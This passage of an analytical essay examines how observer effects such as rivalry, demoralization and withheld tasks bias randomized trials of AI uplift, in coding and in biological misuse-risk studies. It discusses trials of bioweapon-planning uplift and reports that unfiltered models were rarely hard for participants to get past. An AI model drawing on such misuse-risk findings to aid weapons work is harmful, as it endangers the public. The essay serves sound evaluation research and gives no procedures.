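Participants' behavior is more informative than their statements, though it is also ambiguous. Those in the no-AI arm who succeeded at growing cells typically needed four attempts, compared with three in the AI arm, so they had not given up after early failures. But fewer people in the no-AI arm started each task. The researchers tracked 22 steps, and the AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. They estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

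This analysis of steps is the most favourable to AI and the most exposed to observer effects, because the earliest steps, starting a task and requesting materials, depend more on willingness than later work such as keeping cells alive. AI may have made starting easier by explaining what to ask for, but discouraged people in the no-AI arm might also have put off starting. The attendance and frustration data make discouragement the less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out.

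### Questions answered on a computer

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems, some with a time limit of up to 13 hours. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about 3.5 times as high. They report that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

AI helped on seven of the eight sets. On one test about working with human pathogens, people averaged 41% with AI and 10% without it, while experts with only the internet scored 31%. The exception was a long virology exercise for which everyone received the key scientific paper, so there was less for an AI to find. People scored 58% on it without AI and 53% with AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

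Every half hour, participants had to submit their best guess and rate their confidence in it from 1 to 100. This let the researchers follow progress, but it could also have changed how people worked. Someone who would normally read for two hours before forming an opinion had to commit to an answer after 30 minutes, and may then have looked mainly for evidence that supported it. Writing down a confidence of 10 out of 100 might make some people search harder and discourage others. Each submission also reminded participants that someone was assessing them.

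The two arms had the same schedule, but it may not have affected them equally. Participants with AI could submit the chatbot's answer at the first checkpoint and spend the remaining time checking it, while those without AI might have had only a guess to submit, and each later checkpoint would have reminded them that they were stuck.

Participants could also stop once they judged that they had made no substantive progress since the last checkpoint, which gave anyone who resented working without AI an approved way to give up. The hourly pay of $28 for written tasks and $50 for coding gave them a reason to continue, since stopping early ended the paid work on that task. Scores without AI stayed largely flat over time, so people who stopped early probably lost few points. Some of them may also have stopped making a real effort.

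After each task, participants wrote a short reflection, and the suggested questions differed by arm. Those for people without AI asked about obstacles that AI might have helped them overcome. The ten people who did the written tasks alternated between the two conditions for two months, so they were often reminded of how AI might have helped. Because they could predict their next condition, anyone tired of searching by hand could save their energy for a task with AI. The instructions also encouraged people in the AI arm to use it.

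The reflections may also have distorted the evidence on mood. Zhang and colleagues used AI models to label participants' written responses and found that, after adjustment, frustration was about 39 percentage points more common in responses from people who had AI. They tentatively suggest that AI doesn't make tasks feel easier. But the form asked only people with AI to describe times when it had been unhelpful, misleading or frustrating. If the labelled text included those answers, the question may have produced some of the difference.

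Some participants were professional red teamers, whose job is to look for dangerous behaviour in AI models. They may have expected AI to give dangerous help, or hoped to show that it could. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that participants' expectations could have biased the study's estimate.

Observer effects are unlikely to explain much of a gap this large. In the review by McCambridge and colleagues, the pooled odds ratio for the effect of answering questions on people's behaviour was only 1.07. For discouragement alone to lower accuracy from 17% to 5%, it would have had to stop about seven in ten of the people who could have found the right answer. The AI models' own scores are stronger evidence, because they involve no participants who could react to being studied. On the test about human pathogens, AI models working alone averaged 41%, the same as people working with them. The models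 could supply the answers, and people in the AI arm mainly had to accept them.

That also helps explain why the two trials disagree. A user can get full marks on a test by copying a chatbot's correct answer, but in a laboratory they still have to do the procedure by hand. Effort, patience and nerves can therefore affect a laboratory result more, so observer effects are a bigger concern there.

### A pilot with an observer in the room

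Participants were observed directly in an earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The pilot recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had no laboratory experience. Five were randomly assigned to have ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. They could make two attempts at a common, harmless procedure with bacteria that took about three days.

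Three of the five people with AI completed all three days on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. After two attempts, four people with AI and three without had completed them. A final chemical test confirmed the product for three people with AI and two without. Five people per arm are far too few to show whether AI helped, and Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study mainly as a lesson in design.

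They argue that researchers must watch participants directly at all times. One reason is safety, because beginners make mistakes that nobody planned for. The other is that observers learn things that scores don't reveal. For example, when the team tried a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, it often told people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

If safety requires observers, no responsible laboratory trial can include people who work unobserved. Researchers could still vary the number of observers or what participants believe the observers are recording, but they could not measure what a beginner does alone.

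When participants in the pilot were stuck, an expert observer also offered help, such as suggesting another question to ask ChatGPT. Such help probably makes the arms more alike, because people without AI get an adviser too. Romero-Severson and colleagues warn that, because of such help, their success rates are not a ground truth. They recommend giving observers clear rules about when to intervene.

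They also doubt that formal statistical tests make sense in studies this small, and want future trials to treat detailed descriptions of how people work as a main outcome. These descriptions would help explain why AI fails or succeeds, but how people work is also what an observer is most likely to change, as in the World Bank's example of observed classrooms.

### Trials by AI companies

AI companies run their own trials to decide how dangerous a model is. OpenAI published an early one in January 2024, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. Fifty biologists with PhDs and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a ten-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was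 statistically significant.

Later results mostly appear in system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's 2025 trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 found what Zhang and colleagues call notable uplift in planning how to acquire a bioweapon. Anthropic wrote that, in its early results, even the best plans contained mistakes that would have made them fail. In a trial for the Claude Opus 4.5 card, PhD-level biologists scored 1.97 times as high with AI as without it on a virus reconstruction task. For Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, experts scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without it, although no plan was fully viable. Meta's documentation for Llama 4 mentions a trial with beginners but gives no results.

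Companies usually publish participants' backgrounds, the model and the scores. They disclose much less about how they paid participants and what they told them, and both could greatly affect the results of a planning task. If a company pays a flat fee for a written plan, someone with AI can get a long, competent draft in minutes, while someone without it has to work for hours and has no financial reason to do more than the minimum. If the AI group then scores twice as high, that ratio might partly reflect people's reluctance to write long documents without AI. A generous prize for the best plan would make the group without AI work harder and might shrink the ratio, even though the model is the same.

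Instructions could also influence how participants behave. People who learn that a company wants to know whether its model is dangerous may guess that it hopes for a reassuring answer, or may feel a duty to expose a problem. Unless a company publishes its instructions, as METR did, readers can't tell which reaction the wording may have encouraged.

According to Zhang and colleagues, some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants, so one bored person could noticeably change the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the larger, independent Active Site trial, and staff at several AI companies helped design and run it.

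### Paid volunteers and determined attackers

Hong and colleagues wanted to simulate a beginner learning laboratory skills without a teacher. Their participants knew about as much as such a beginner, but paid, supervised students otherwise have little in common with someone secretly building a weapon. Trials like this could therefore overstate or understate the danger.

One reason the trial may overstate misuse risk is that the volunteers had more support than an attacker might. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory with materials supplied, while an attacker would have to obtain everything without attracting attention. They also never had to combine the separate tasks into one process. The timetable and wages kept most of them coming for eight weeks, whereas a lone attacker with nobody expecting him to show up might give up sooner.

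Volunteers also had no reason to hide what they were doing. The AI models in the Active Site trial ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. Zhang and colleagues found that about 90% of people with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. This suggests that safeguards would not stop an attacker either, but the participants were doing approved work and risked nothing by asking. Someone who fears being caught might ask vaguer questions and get vaguer answers. That fear could also make them clumsier at delicate work, much as an audience does.

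The main argument that the trial understates misuse risk is that an attacker would be more determined than the volunteers. Active Site's volunteers stopped after 156 hours and were not allowed to study the tasks at home. An attacker could work on them day and night for a year, and could ask for advice on internet forums or by email, which the trial prohibited. An attacker would also have a strong reason to become good at using AI, whereas 40% of the volunteers who had it never uploaded an image for it to analyse. AI models have also improved a great deal since mid-2025. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as an estimate of worst-case risk.

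Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that accounts for an attacker's persistence. The number of people in the AI arm should be about one divided by the chance that an attacker would stop using the AI after a recent failure. If that chance is 1%, the trial needs at least 100 people, because someone who rarely gives up may eventually benefit from help that works only one time in a hundred. The rule is rough because 100 people who each try once don't learn from their mistakes as one person trying 100 times would.

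Higher pay could make volunteers more determined, but only up to a point. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider paying people enough to imitate an attacker's motivation, and worry that this would attract people who care mainly about the money. Ethics rules also forbid payments large enough to be coercive. Payments within those rules can't reproduce the motivation that comes from a grudge or an ideology, and a student who wants a bonus may still stop when the task becomes unpleasant.

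Most of these differences affect how likely anyone is to succeed, with or without AI, and their effect on uplift depends on how researchers measure uplift. Suppose 5% of beginners succeed in eight weeks without AI and 7% with it, a risk ratio of 1.4. If only one attacker in ten could obtain the materials, the rates would fall to 0.5% and 0.7%. The ratio would be unchanged, but AI would add only 0.2 successes per 100 attackers instead of 2. If instead all attackers had the materials and kept trying for six periods of eight weeks, with the same chance of success in each, about 26% would succeed without AI and 35% with it. The ratio would fall slightly, to 1.3, but AI would add nearly 9 successes per 100 attackers.

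A difference between volunteers and attackers changes the ratio substantially only if it matters much more with AI than without it. Effort might be such a difference. The Active Site trial did not vary effort, but Hong and colleagues checked whether the benefit of AI in growing cells depended on other characteristics of the participants. People who scored higher on a reasoning test were more likely to succeed, by about the same amount in both arms. People with more experience of chatbots seemed to gain less from AI, contrary to the assumption behind the case for understatement, but chance could easily explain this. Within the AI arm, heavier users were not clearly more successful either. These estimates are all imprecise, but they do not support the idea that a cleverer or more practised attacker would gain proportionally more from mid-2025 AI than the volunteers did.

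## Trial designs that measure or reduce observer effects

Most AI trials, including Active Site's, observe all participants in much the same way, so measuring the effect of observation requires a different design. The remedies practitioners usually suggest, such as equal contact with staff, reduce observer effects but don't show how much bias remains.

### Randomizing observation as well as AI

A two-by-two trial measures the differential observer effect most directly. Researchers randomize every participant twice, once to work with or without AI and once to more or less visible observation. In a coding trial, developers under visible observation might record their screens and talk each week to a researcher who has watched the recordings. For the other developers, software would log when they finished each task, and no researcher would contact them until the trial ended.

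Suppose the four groups get these average scores out of 100. The numbers are invented.

| Observation | With AI | Without AI | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| More visible | 64 | 50 | 14 |
| Less visible | 58 | 48 | 10 |

Visible observation adds 6 points with AI and 2 points without it, so the differential observer effect is 4 points. An ordinary trial has only one of these rows. If it recorded screens, it would measure a 14-point benefit from AI but couldn't show that the benefit is only 10 points when people feel less watched.

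People in the bottom row have also signed a consent form and know that researchers will see their results. The 4 points therefore measure the effect of extra observation, not the effect of being in a study. The trial also can't isolate rivalry and demoralization, because people without AI in both rows know that others have it. To measure those reactions, researchers would have to randomize whether the no-AI arm knows about the AI arm. The Heidelberg essay trial plans to conceal the other arm from all its students, so it can't measure these reactions.

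The ginkgo trial by McCarney and colleagues is a medical precedent for the two-by-two design, since it randomized both the drug and the number of home visits. They chose the sample size to test the drug, not to compare the levels of attention. Before randomization, they asked participants how often they would like to be visited. About two-thirds had no preference, and the others' preferences were spread similarly across the groups, so disappointment with the assigned number of visits probably did not cause the difference in test scores. An AI trial could easily ask the same question about AI access, though developers would probably have stronger preferences than dementia patients did.

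In the ginkgo trial, about 30% of the frequently visited group did not complete their follow-up as planned, compared with 14% of the other group. More demanding observation can produce more missing data, which makes the groups harder to compare.

### How many people the design needs

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the 80% chance).

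With N people in two equal arms, the standard error of the AI effect is 2/√N standard deviations. The standard error of the differential observer effect is 4/√N, twice as large, because it is the difference between two AI effects, each estimated from half the people. Solving for N gives:

- For an AI effect of 0.4 standard deviations, N = (2.8 × 2 ÷ 0.4)² = 196, or 98 per arm.
- For a differential observer effect of 0.4, N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.4)² = 784, or 196 in each of the four groups.
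- For a differential observer effect of 0.2, N = (2.8 × 4 ÷ 0.2)² = 3,136.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives the same rule of thumb, that testing an interaction takes about four times as many people as testing a main effect. It also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects, which would raise the required sample size from 784 to about 1,330.

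The largest of these samples is probably the most realistic. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and performance, which corresponds to about 0.22 standard deviations. If monitoring had that effect only in the AI arm, the differential effect would be 0.22 standard deviations. If it affected both arms in the same direction, the differential effect would be smaller.

The median trial in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues had 110 participants, which would give about 27 per group in a two-by-two design. A trial of that size would have only an 18% chance of detecting a differential observer effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and the effect would have to exceed one standard deviation to give an 80% chance of detection. A non-significant result would not rule out a substantial effect, because the margin of error would be about plus or minus 0.75 standard deviations.

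Only three of the 16 studies in those interviews had more than 1,000 participants. A laboratory trial with 784 people that ran as long as Active Site's (156 hours per person) would take more than 120,000 hours of participants' time. Short online writing tasks are a much better place to start, because Noy and Zhang recruited 453 professionals for theirs.

Researchers can reduce these sample sizes by testing people before randomizing them. If scores on that test have a correlation of 0.7 with final scores, adjusting for them removes about half of the unexplained variation and reduces the required sample from 784 to about 400. Researchers can also randomize which people are observed and which of each person's tasks are done with AI. If scores on two tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, 196 people who each do one task with AI and one without would be enough. But this brings back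 the drawbacks of having people switch between conditions. Small trials could also pool their results if they all varied observation in the same way. Seven trials of median size would together have nearly 784 people.

### The closest experiments with AI

No published trial appears to have randomized both access to AI and how visible the observation was. Almog's image-sorting experiment comes closest, but all its workers had AI. When the evaluator could see how much workers relied on the AI, they switched to its answer in 26.2% of cases instead of 30.5%, and their final accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

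Workers had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, so their first answers are a rough substitute for a no-AI arm. Visibility did not change the accuracy of those first answers, although workers spent about 10% longer on them. Visibility seems to have affected accuracy only in the part of the work that involved AI, making the AI look 2.7 percentage points less useful than it was in private.

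The substitute is imperfect because workers knew a recommendation was coming and may have put less effort into their first answers than people without AI would. The evaluator also saw every worker's final accuracy, so the experiment measures the effect of letting others see that a worker relies on AI, not the effect of being watched in general.

Almog's companion paper, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), used the same task with participants from Prolific, whose pay did not depend on what others thought of them. The control group followed the AI 44% of the time. Participants whose reliance was visible still followed it 4.5 percentage points less often, and they also performed worse. This was a relative drop of 10% in following the AI, compared with 14% when a contract extension was at stake. Researchers who read chat logs usually have no power over participants'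 careers, but this result suggests that reading the logs could still discourage participants from using the AI.

### Varying people's odds or their enthusiasm

Medical researchers have proposed other designs for separating a treatment's effect from the effect of people's reactions to it. *Accounting for behavior in treatment effects* proposes a design based on the idea that patients may change their behaviour more if they think they probably have the real drug. Researchers can tell some patients that the odds of getting it are three to one in favour, and others that the odds are even. Comparing placebo patients in the two groups shows the effect of behaviour alone. If the drug's advantage over the placebo also differs between the groups, the drug and behaviour interact.

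*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* describes a version of this design called "randomization to randomization probabilities". It could help with a basic problem of blinded trials, which is that they don't test a drug under the conditions in which people will use it. Blinding removes the effect of patients' expectations, but doctors don't normally prescribe pills that may or may not be a placebo.

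The design might work for comparing two models behind the same interface, but not for comparing AI with no AI, because participants can see whether they have a chatbot. Researchers could tell some people they have a 25% chance of getting the newer model and others they have a 75% chance, then assign the models with those odds. The uneven groups would require a sample a third larger than that of an ordinary two-by-two trial.

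*Using instrumental variables to disentangle treatment and placebo effects* (Chaibub Neto, 2016) proposes a method that can also be used without blinding. Researchers randomize the treatment and, separately, whether staff have encouraging conversations with patients to increase their desire to get better. An AI trial could do the same by giving half of each arm an enthusiastic talk about what AI can do. Methods of this kind assume that the encouragement affects results only through people's state of mind, so the talk should contain no practical tips. A useful tip would improve results even for someone who found the talk unconvincing.

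### Tools that reduce the bias

Most research teams can't afford 784 participants, but they can still make observer effects smaller.

| Tool | What it reduces | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sham AI | Differences in belief between the arms | Deception, which people may see through |
| Weaker AI instead of none | Resentment, rivalry and cheating | No comparison with working without AI |
| Equal attention to both arms | Unequal observation | Staff can't give extra help to one arm |
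| Warm-up period | Early self-consciousness | Extra paid time |
| Unobtrusive logs | Reminders of being watched | Less detail about how people work |
| Performance pay | Low effort | More reason to cheat |
| Promised later access | Resentment in the no-AI arm | People may postpone work |
| Amnesty questions | Hidden contamination | Depends on honest answers |
| Staggered roll-out | The sense of being denied AI | Short comparison period |
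| Randomizing people instead of tasks | Withheld tasks and uneven effort | Many more participants |

A sham AI is convincing when it supposedly works in the background, as in the word-puzzle experiments, but someone who asks a sham chatbot to fix a program will notice within minutes that it can't. Giving the control arm a weaker model, as in METR's recent pilot, is more practical, but it can't show how much AI adds to internet search, which is often the question in a misuse-risk trial. Researchers can instead give the no-AI arm another new tool, such as a searchable library of laboratory manuals, so that both arms have something new to try. However, a good library would make the AI's benefit look smaller than it would in a comparison with ordinary search.

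*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if only the AI arm gets a course in using AI, the course may also teach that arm some biology and inflate the difference between the arms. It suggests training both arms, as Active Site did, but this equal attention may increase resentment in the no-AI arm. Researchers could avoid both problems by giving the course only to the AI arm, using examples unrelated to biology, and giving the other arm equally long training in internet search.

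A warm-up works best before random assignment, with any recording already on. Programmers might get used to being observed after a few practice sessions, as the doctors in Tanzania did. These sessions can also provide baseline scores, which reduce the required sample size. Discarding data from the first weeks after assignment is riskier, because AI may help most when people are getting started, and the results would miss that benefit. A warm-up before assignment cannot prevent participants from resenting the group they are put in.

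Participants can agree to unobtrusive measurement at the start of a trial and then see no recording light or daily form to remind them of it. The main outcome in Tabach's experiment was the text that people submitted anyway, and Microsoft's Copilot experiment used the company's ordinary software logs. These records are good for measuring what people finished, but not for detecting whether they were bored, stuck or secretly using another chatbot.

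### Pay, promises and cheating

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends hourly pay suited to participants' skills, plus bonuses for reaching milestones, because real attackers may be highly motivated. Bonuses could also reduce observer effects, since people who are already trying hard have less room to try harder when observed. But Paskov and colleagues point out that strong incentives tempt participants in the no-AI arm to cheat.

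A bonus for the best result in the whole trial makes people without AI compete against those who have it, which could produce rivalry or make them give up. Researchers can avoid this by paying for absolute scores or by ranking people only against others in the same arm, as Almog did when choosing workers to rehire.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests offering the no-AI arm access to AI after the study. This is fair and may reduce resentment, but it could backfire when participants bring their own work, because a developer who will get the AI next month has a reason to postpone her hardest tasks. The offer is also worth little to someone who already pays for a chatbot. In biology trials, researchers would have to offer an ordinary subscription, because giving out models without safety filters as a reward would be irresponsible.

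Some experts interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommend an amnesty after the study, in which participants can admit to breaking the rules without penalty. They propose excluding the data of those who confess, but it is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and then check how much the result changes when those participants are excluded.

People may also stay silent despite an amnesty. Almog cites a university survey in which people under-reported their use of AI because they wanted to make a good impression. Almog and colleagues tried paying participants who wrote photo captions a bonus if their answer about using AI matched the result from AI detection software. Predicting that result is not quite the same as telling the truth, since someone who used AI but rewrote its text might expect the software to miss it and lie to earn the bonus. Almog and colleagues present the method as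 a complement to checking for pasted text, and it works only when the outcome is writing.

### Changing who or what is randomized

Randomizing people instead of tasks, one of the options METR considered for its redesign, discourages participants from withholding tasks and prevents them from making AI look good by working quickly with it and slowly without it. Almog assigned each worker to a single condition partly to avoid experimenter demand. However, this design gives less precise estimates for the same number of people. If two tasks by the same person have a correlation of 0.5, then 49 people who each do one task with AI and one without can estimate the AI's effect as precisely as 196 people split evenly between two arms.

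Companies can avoid much of people's reluctance to work without AI by staggering the roll-out. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that this adds little burden, because companies often can't give a new tool to everyone at once anyway. If the company randomizes the order, the people still waiting form a temporary no-AI arm. The wait has to be long enough to measure the effect but short enough that people don't find their own AI. Staff who know they are about to get the tool might also postpone work, as in a trial that promises later access.

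Researchers can also avoid denying people AI by not running a trial. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on internal company data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the capabilities of Anthropic's models were advancing about twice as fast (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research on AI.

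Nobody had to work without AI for this estimate, so resentment and withheld tasks could not distort it. But METR also had no comparison group to show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate also concerns the progress of a company's models, not how much faster one person finishes a task.

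### Consent and concealment

Research ethics largely rules out the simplest way to hide observation from participants, which is not to tell them about it. Besides disclosure, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls for researchers to check that participants understand what they are agreeing to and to let them consent separately to different uses of their data.

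Separate consent for screen recording complicates a two-by-two trial. If people can refuse recording after random assignment, those who remain in the visibly recorded groups will be unusually relaxed about it. Researchers can solve this by enrolling only people who agree beforehand to either level of observation. The comparison is then fair, but it leaves out the people who most dislike being recorded and who might have reacted most strongly.

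Researchers can run a two-by-two trial without lying to participants by recording half of them, not recording the others, and telling both groups the truth. Falsely promising privacy would be much harder to justify, because people might type things to a chatbot that they would never have shown a researcher. Explaining the deception in a debriefing afterwards can't undo that disclosure.

Almog's experiment shows what a review board may accept. Workers applied for a job with a registered company called BuildingAI, and the job post did not mention research. But the evaluator was real, and Almog told workers truthfully what the evaluator would see. After the debriefing, one of the 450 workers withdrew their data. One withdrawal has little effect on the results, but if many people with embarrassing chat logs withdrew from an AI trial, most would be from the AI arm, which could bias the comparison.

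Almog had planned to give workers public feedback that would show whether they relied on AI more than average. The university's review committee worried that this comparison could harm them, so workers could object to it, and a single objection would remove it for everyone. About 30% objected, so none of the feedback included the comparison.

Researchers can also conceal the hypothesis while being open about the treatment. *Considerations of trial design and conduct in behavioral interventions* gives the example of a pain trial whose real purpose is to study whether patients stick to a programme. Patients know which programme they have, but that doesn't reveal what the researchers are testing. Tabach's recruitment message was likewise true but broader than the hypothesis. Concealment is harder when the hypothesis is that AI helps, because giving someone a chatbot and timing their work largely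 reveals it.

Researchers have the least freedom to conceal observation in laboratory trials. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises them to submit their plans to a review board and consult outside experts, since participants could get hurt. Participants need to know who is supervising them and how to get help, even if that makes the observation more obvious.

### What current guidance asks for

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) lists Hawthorne effects, compensatory rivalry and resentful demoralization as threats to a trial's validity, and correctly describes which way rivalry and demoralization bias the result. One of its 33 guidelines tells researchers to identify and address Hawthorne effects, novelty effects and differences in motivation, but doesn't explain how to measure any of them.

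Other guidelines recommend collecting baseline scores before random assignment, logging effort, interviewing participants and reporting who was blinded. Effort logs alone can't identify rivalry, because people without AI may spend longer on a task either to compete with the AI arm or because the task takes longer by hand. None of the guidelines suggests randomizing how visible the observation is to participants.

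The list also combines novelty and Hawthorne effects in one entry, and its example is people whose excitement about a new AI tool wears off. A researcher who followed this example would check whether the AI's benefit shrinks over time. That check could reveal a novelty effect, but it would miss a steady reaction to having one's screen recorded.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers less on this subject. Its 28 criteria apply to tests of AI models working alone, and only an appendix covers trials with human participants. The appendix gives useful advice on pay, training and cheating, and warns that people in the AI arm may use AI too much or too little. It doesn't name Hawthorne effects, rivalry or demoralization. It recommends monitoring participants' devices to catch cheating, but doesn't mention that monitoring could change how they work.

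Paskov and colleagues link expectancy effects to analysis after the trial, which can help only if the researchers collected the right data. Researchers who follow all this advice will know which reactions to worry about and how to prevent some of them, but they will need methods from other fields to measure them. For trials too small for a two-by-two design, a reasonable minimum would be to ask participants before random assignment which arm they hope for, and to publish the exact instructions and recording arrangements for each arm.

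## What the bias does to estimates of risk and of benefit

Observer effects matter in practice if they change a decision, such as whether to buy an AI tool or restrict a model. Whether they do depends on the size and direction of the bias in the estimate, and on what the decision-maker loses from an error in either direction.

### Which way each reaction pushes the estimate

| Reaction | Where it acts | Measured uplift | Reason or condition |
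|---|---|---|---|
| Extra effort when watched | Both arms, perhaps unequally | Rises or falls | Depends on which arm gains more from the effort |
| Overuse of AI to please the researchers | AI arm | Rises or falls | Depends on whether the extra use helps or wastes time |
| Belief in AI | Mostly the AI arm | Rises or falls | Confident people may persist for longer or trust wrong answers |
| Compensatory rivalry | No-AI arm | Falls | People without AI do better than usual |
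| Resentful demoralization | No-AI arm | Rises | People without AI do worse than usual |
| Task withholding | Both arms, because tasks are missing | Falls | Assumes AI would help most with the missing tasks |
| Contamination | No-AI arm | Falls | Assumes AI helps; if it does harm, the harm looks smaller |

More of these reactions lower measured uplift than raise it, but the net bias could still be upward, because one strong reaction can outweigh several weak ones. The evidence is also much stronger for some reactions than for others. Many developers told METR that they had withheld tasks, but almost no one has shown that rivalry occurred in an AI trial.

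### Why "conservative" depends on the decision

Researchers often call an estimate conservative when they think any error makes the effect look smaller than it is. METR argued this way when it called the speed-up in its second coding trial a likely lower bound. Underestimating the effect is cautious when the claim is that AI makes developers faster, but dangerous in an assessment of misuse risk, because it makes a model look safer than it is.

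Suppose a company adds safeguards to any model that at least doubles beginners' success rate at a dangerous task. A new model multiplies that rate by 2.2, but rivalry raises the success rate in the no-AI arm by a fifth, so the measured ratio is only 1.8 and the company releases the model without the safeguards. Now suppose a software firm will buy an AI tool if it saves at least 10% of programmers' time. The tool saves 15%, but rivalry makes the no-AI arm 8% faster, so the measured saving is about 8% and the firm doesn't buy the tool. The AI company may not be able to undo its mistake, whereas the software firm has lost some money and can run another test next year.

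An overestimate has the opposite consequences. If demoralized participants make a tool look better than it is, a firm may pay for something that doesn't help, or cut staff it still needs. In a misuse assessment, the same error leads to safeguards the model doesn't need. Filters, for example, can block biologists' legitimate questions, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes manual vetting for users who want an exemption from its filters. These burdens are much less harmful than a biological attack.

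Paskov and colleagues warn that weak studies may create false confidence or trigger needlessly burdensome obligations. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, worry mainly about false confidence. They blame safety assessments that use inadequate benchmarks and put too much weight on tacit knowledge (skills that are hard to write down), and they don't discuss observer effects. A trial that understated uplift because of rivalry would add to this false confidence.

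A single estimate can also bear on both risk and benefit. METR studies developers' productivity because it affects how quickly AI could speed up AI research, which many people consider a danger. An estimate that is too low is cautious for a manager considering buying a coding tool, but not for someone forecasting how soon AI research might accelerate. Whether the estimate is conservative therefore depends on the decision it informs.

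The asymmetry should also affect where researchers spend their money. Contamination and rivalry are the most serious threats to a misuse-risk trial, so it makes sense to block chatbots thoroughly and avoid prizes that make the two arms compete. In a trial meant to justify buying a tool, demoralization and staff who encourage only the AI arm are greater concerns.

### How large an effect would change a conclusion

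A simple formula shows how an assumed observer effect would change a published result:

Adjusted ratio = measured ratio × (no-AI factor ÷ AI factor)

Each factor is the number by which being studied multiplied the average outcome in that arm. For example, if being studied raised success in the no-AI arm from 50% to 55%, the no-AI factor is 1.1. The formula works for times as well as success rates.

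The table applies this reasoning to three trials. The effects in the middle column are assumptions chosen to show how sensitive each result is, and no trial found them.

| Published result | Assumption | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|
| Becker and colleagues: tasks took 19% longer with AI | Being studied made no-AI tasks 16% faster and left AI tasks unchanged | No slowdown |
| The same | Being studied raised output on no-AI tasks by 7% | 11% slowdown |
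| METR, newly recruited developers: 4% less time with AI | Demoralization made no-AI tasks 4% slower | No speed-up |
| The same | Developers withheld a fifth of their work, on which AI would have halved the time | 13% less time |
| Hong and colleagues, growing cells: risk ratio 1.25 | Demoralization cost the no-AI arm 6 percentage points | 1.12 |
| The same | Rivalry added 6 points to the no-AI arm | 1.40 |
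| Hong and colleagues, all three core tasks: risk ratio 0.79 | Rivalry produced two of the no-AI arm's five successes | 1.32 |
| The same | Demoralization prevented two more successes | 0.56 |

The assumption needed to remove the slowdown in METR's first trial is extreme. Finishing tasks in 16% less time means producing 19% more per hour, while the studies of workplace monitoring suggested effects ranging from about 4% less output to 7% more. De Quidt and colleagues did find a gap equivalent to roughly 18% of output between people asked to do more as a favor and people asked to do less. But METR made no such request, and screen recording is more likely to have reduced the measured slowdown than to have caused it.

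Several smaller effects could still together account for much of the slowdown. If being studied raised output on no-AI tasks by 7%, and overuse of AI made AI tasks 5% slower, the slowdown would shrink to about 6%. The confidence interval would run from a 9% speed-up to a 24% slowdown, so the trial would no longer show that AI slowed these developers down. Their forecast that AI would save 24% of their time could be right only if the effect were much larger, with being studied cutting the time for no-AI tasks by about 36%.

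The result of METR's second trial is much more fragile, because the estimated speed-up for new developers is so small. A 4% reaction to being observed would remove it, and that is within the range found in the monitoring studies. Withheld tasks could have a larger effect in the other direction, but nobody knows how much time AI would have saved on them, so the 13% in the table is only an illustration.

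In the cell-growing task, 6 points is between four and five people out of 76. Rivalry of that size corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.27, slightly above the pooled 1.21 from McCambridge and colleagues. Their figure is for the effect on one group, but the bias depends on the difference between two arms, which is likely to be smaller, so 6 points is a fairly generous assumption. Even so, the estimate would favor AI in both cases. Demoralization would have to reach 13.5 points, or about ten people who would otherwise have succeeded, to remove the advantage.

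The statistical significance of the cell-growing result is more sensitive to this bias. Among the 128 participants who attended enough sessions, 51 of 64 with AI succeeded and 40 of 64 without it. Hong and colleagues report a risk ratio of 1.28 and a one-sided p-value of 0.025 for this group. If demoralization caused two of the failures in the no-AI arm, the p-value without it would have been about 0.06, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A reader who cares only about that threshold could therefore reach a different conclusion, although the risk ratio would still be about 1.21.

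The main result is the most fragile because it rests on only nine successes. The choice of statistical method affects it as much as the reactions of two people. When Hong and colleagues used a model that pooled information across tasks, their estimate for the same three tasks also rose to 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Observer effects are one of several reasons not to read much into whether this ratio is above or below 1.

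Low effort could also change the result of a planning trial. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, experts scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7. If the experts without AI would have scored 0.45 by trying as hard as an attacker, the ratio would be 1.4. Anthropic's finding that no plan was fully viable doesn't depend on the group without AI, so rivalry and demoralization in that group can't bias it. But the finding could still be too reassuring if the experts with AI didn't try hard.

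### Why the published intervals don't cover this bias

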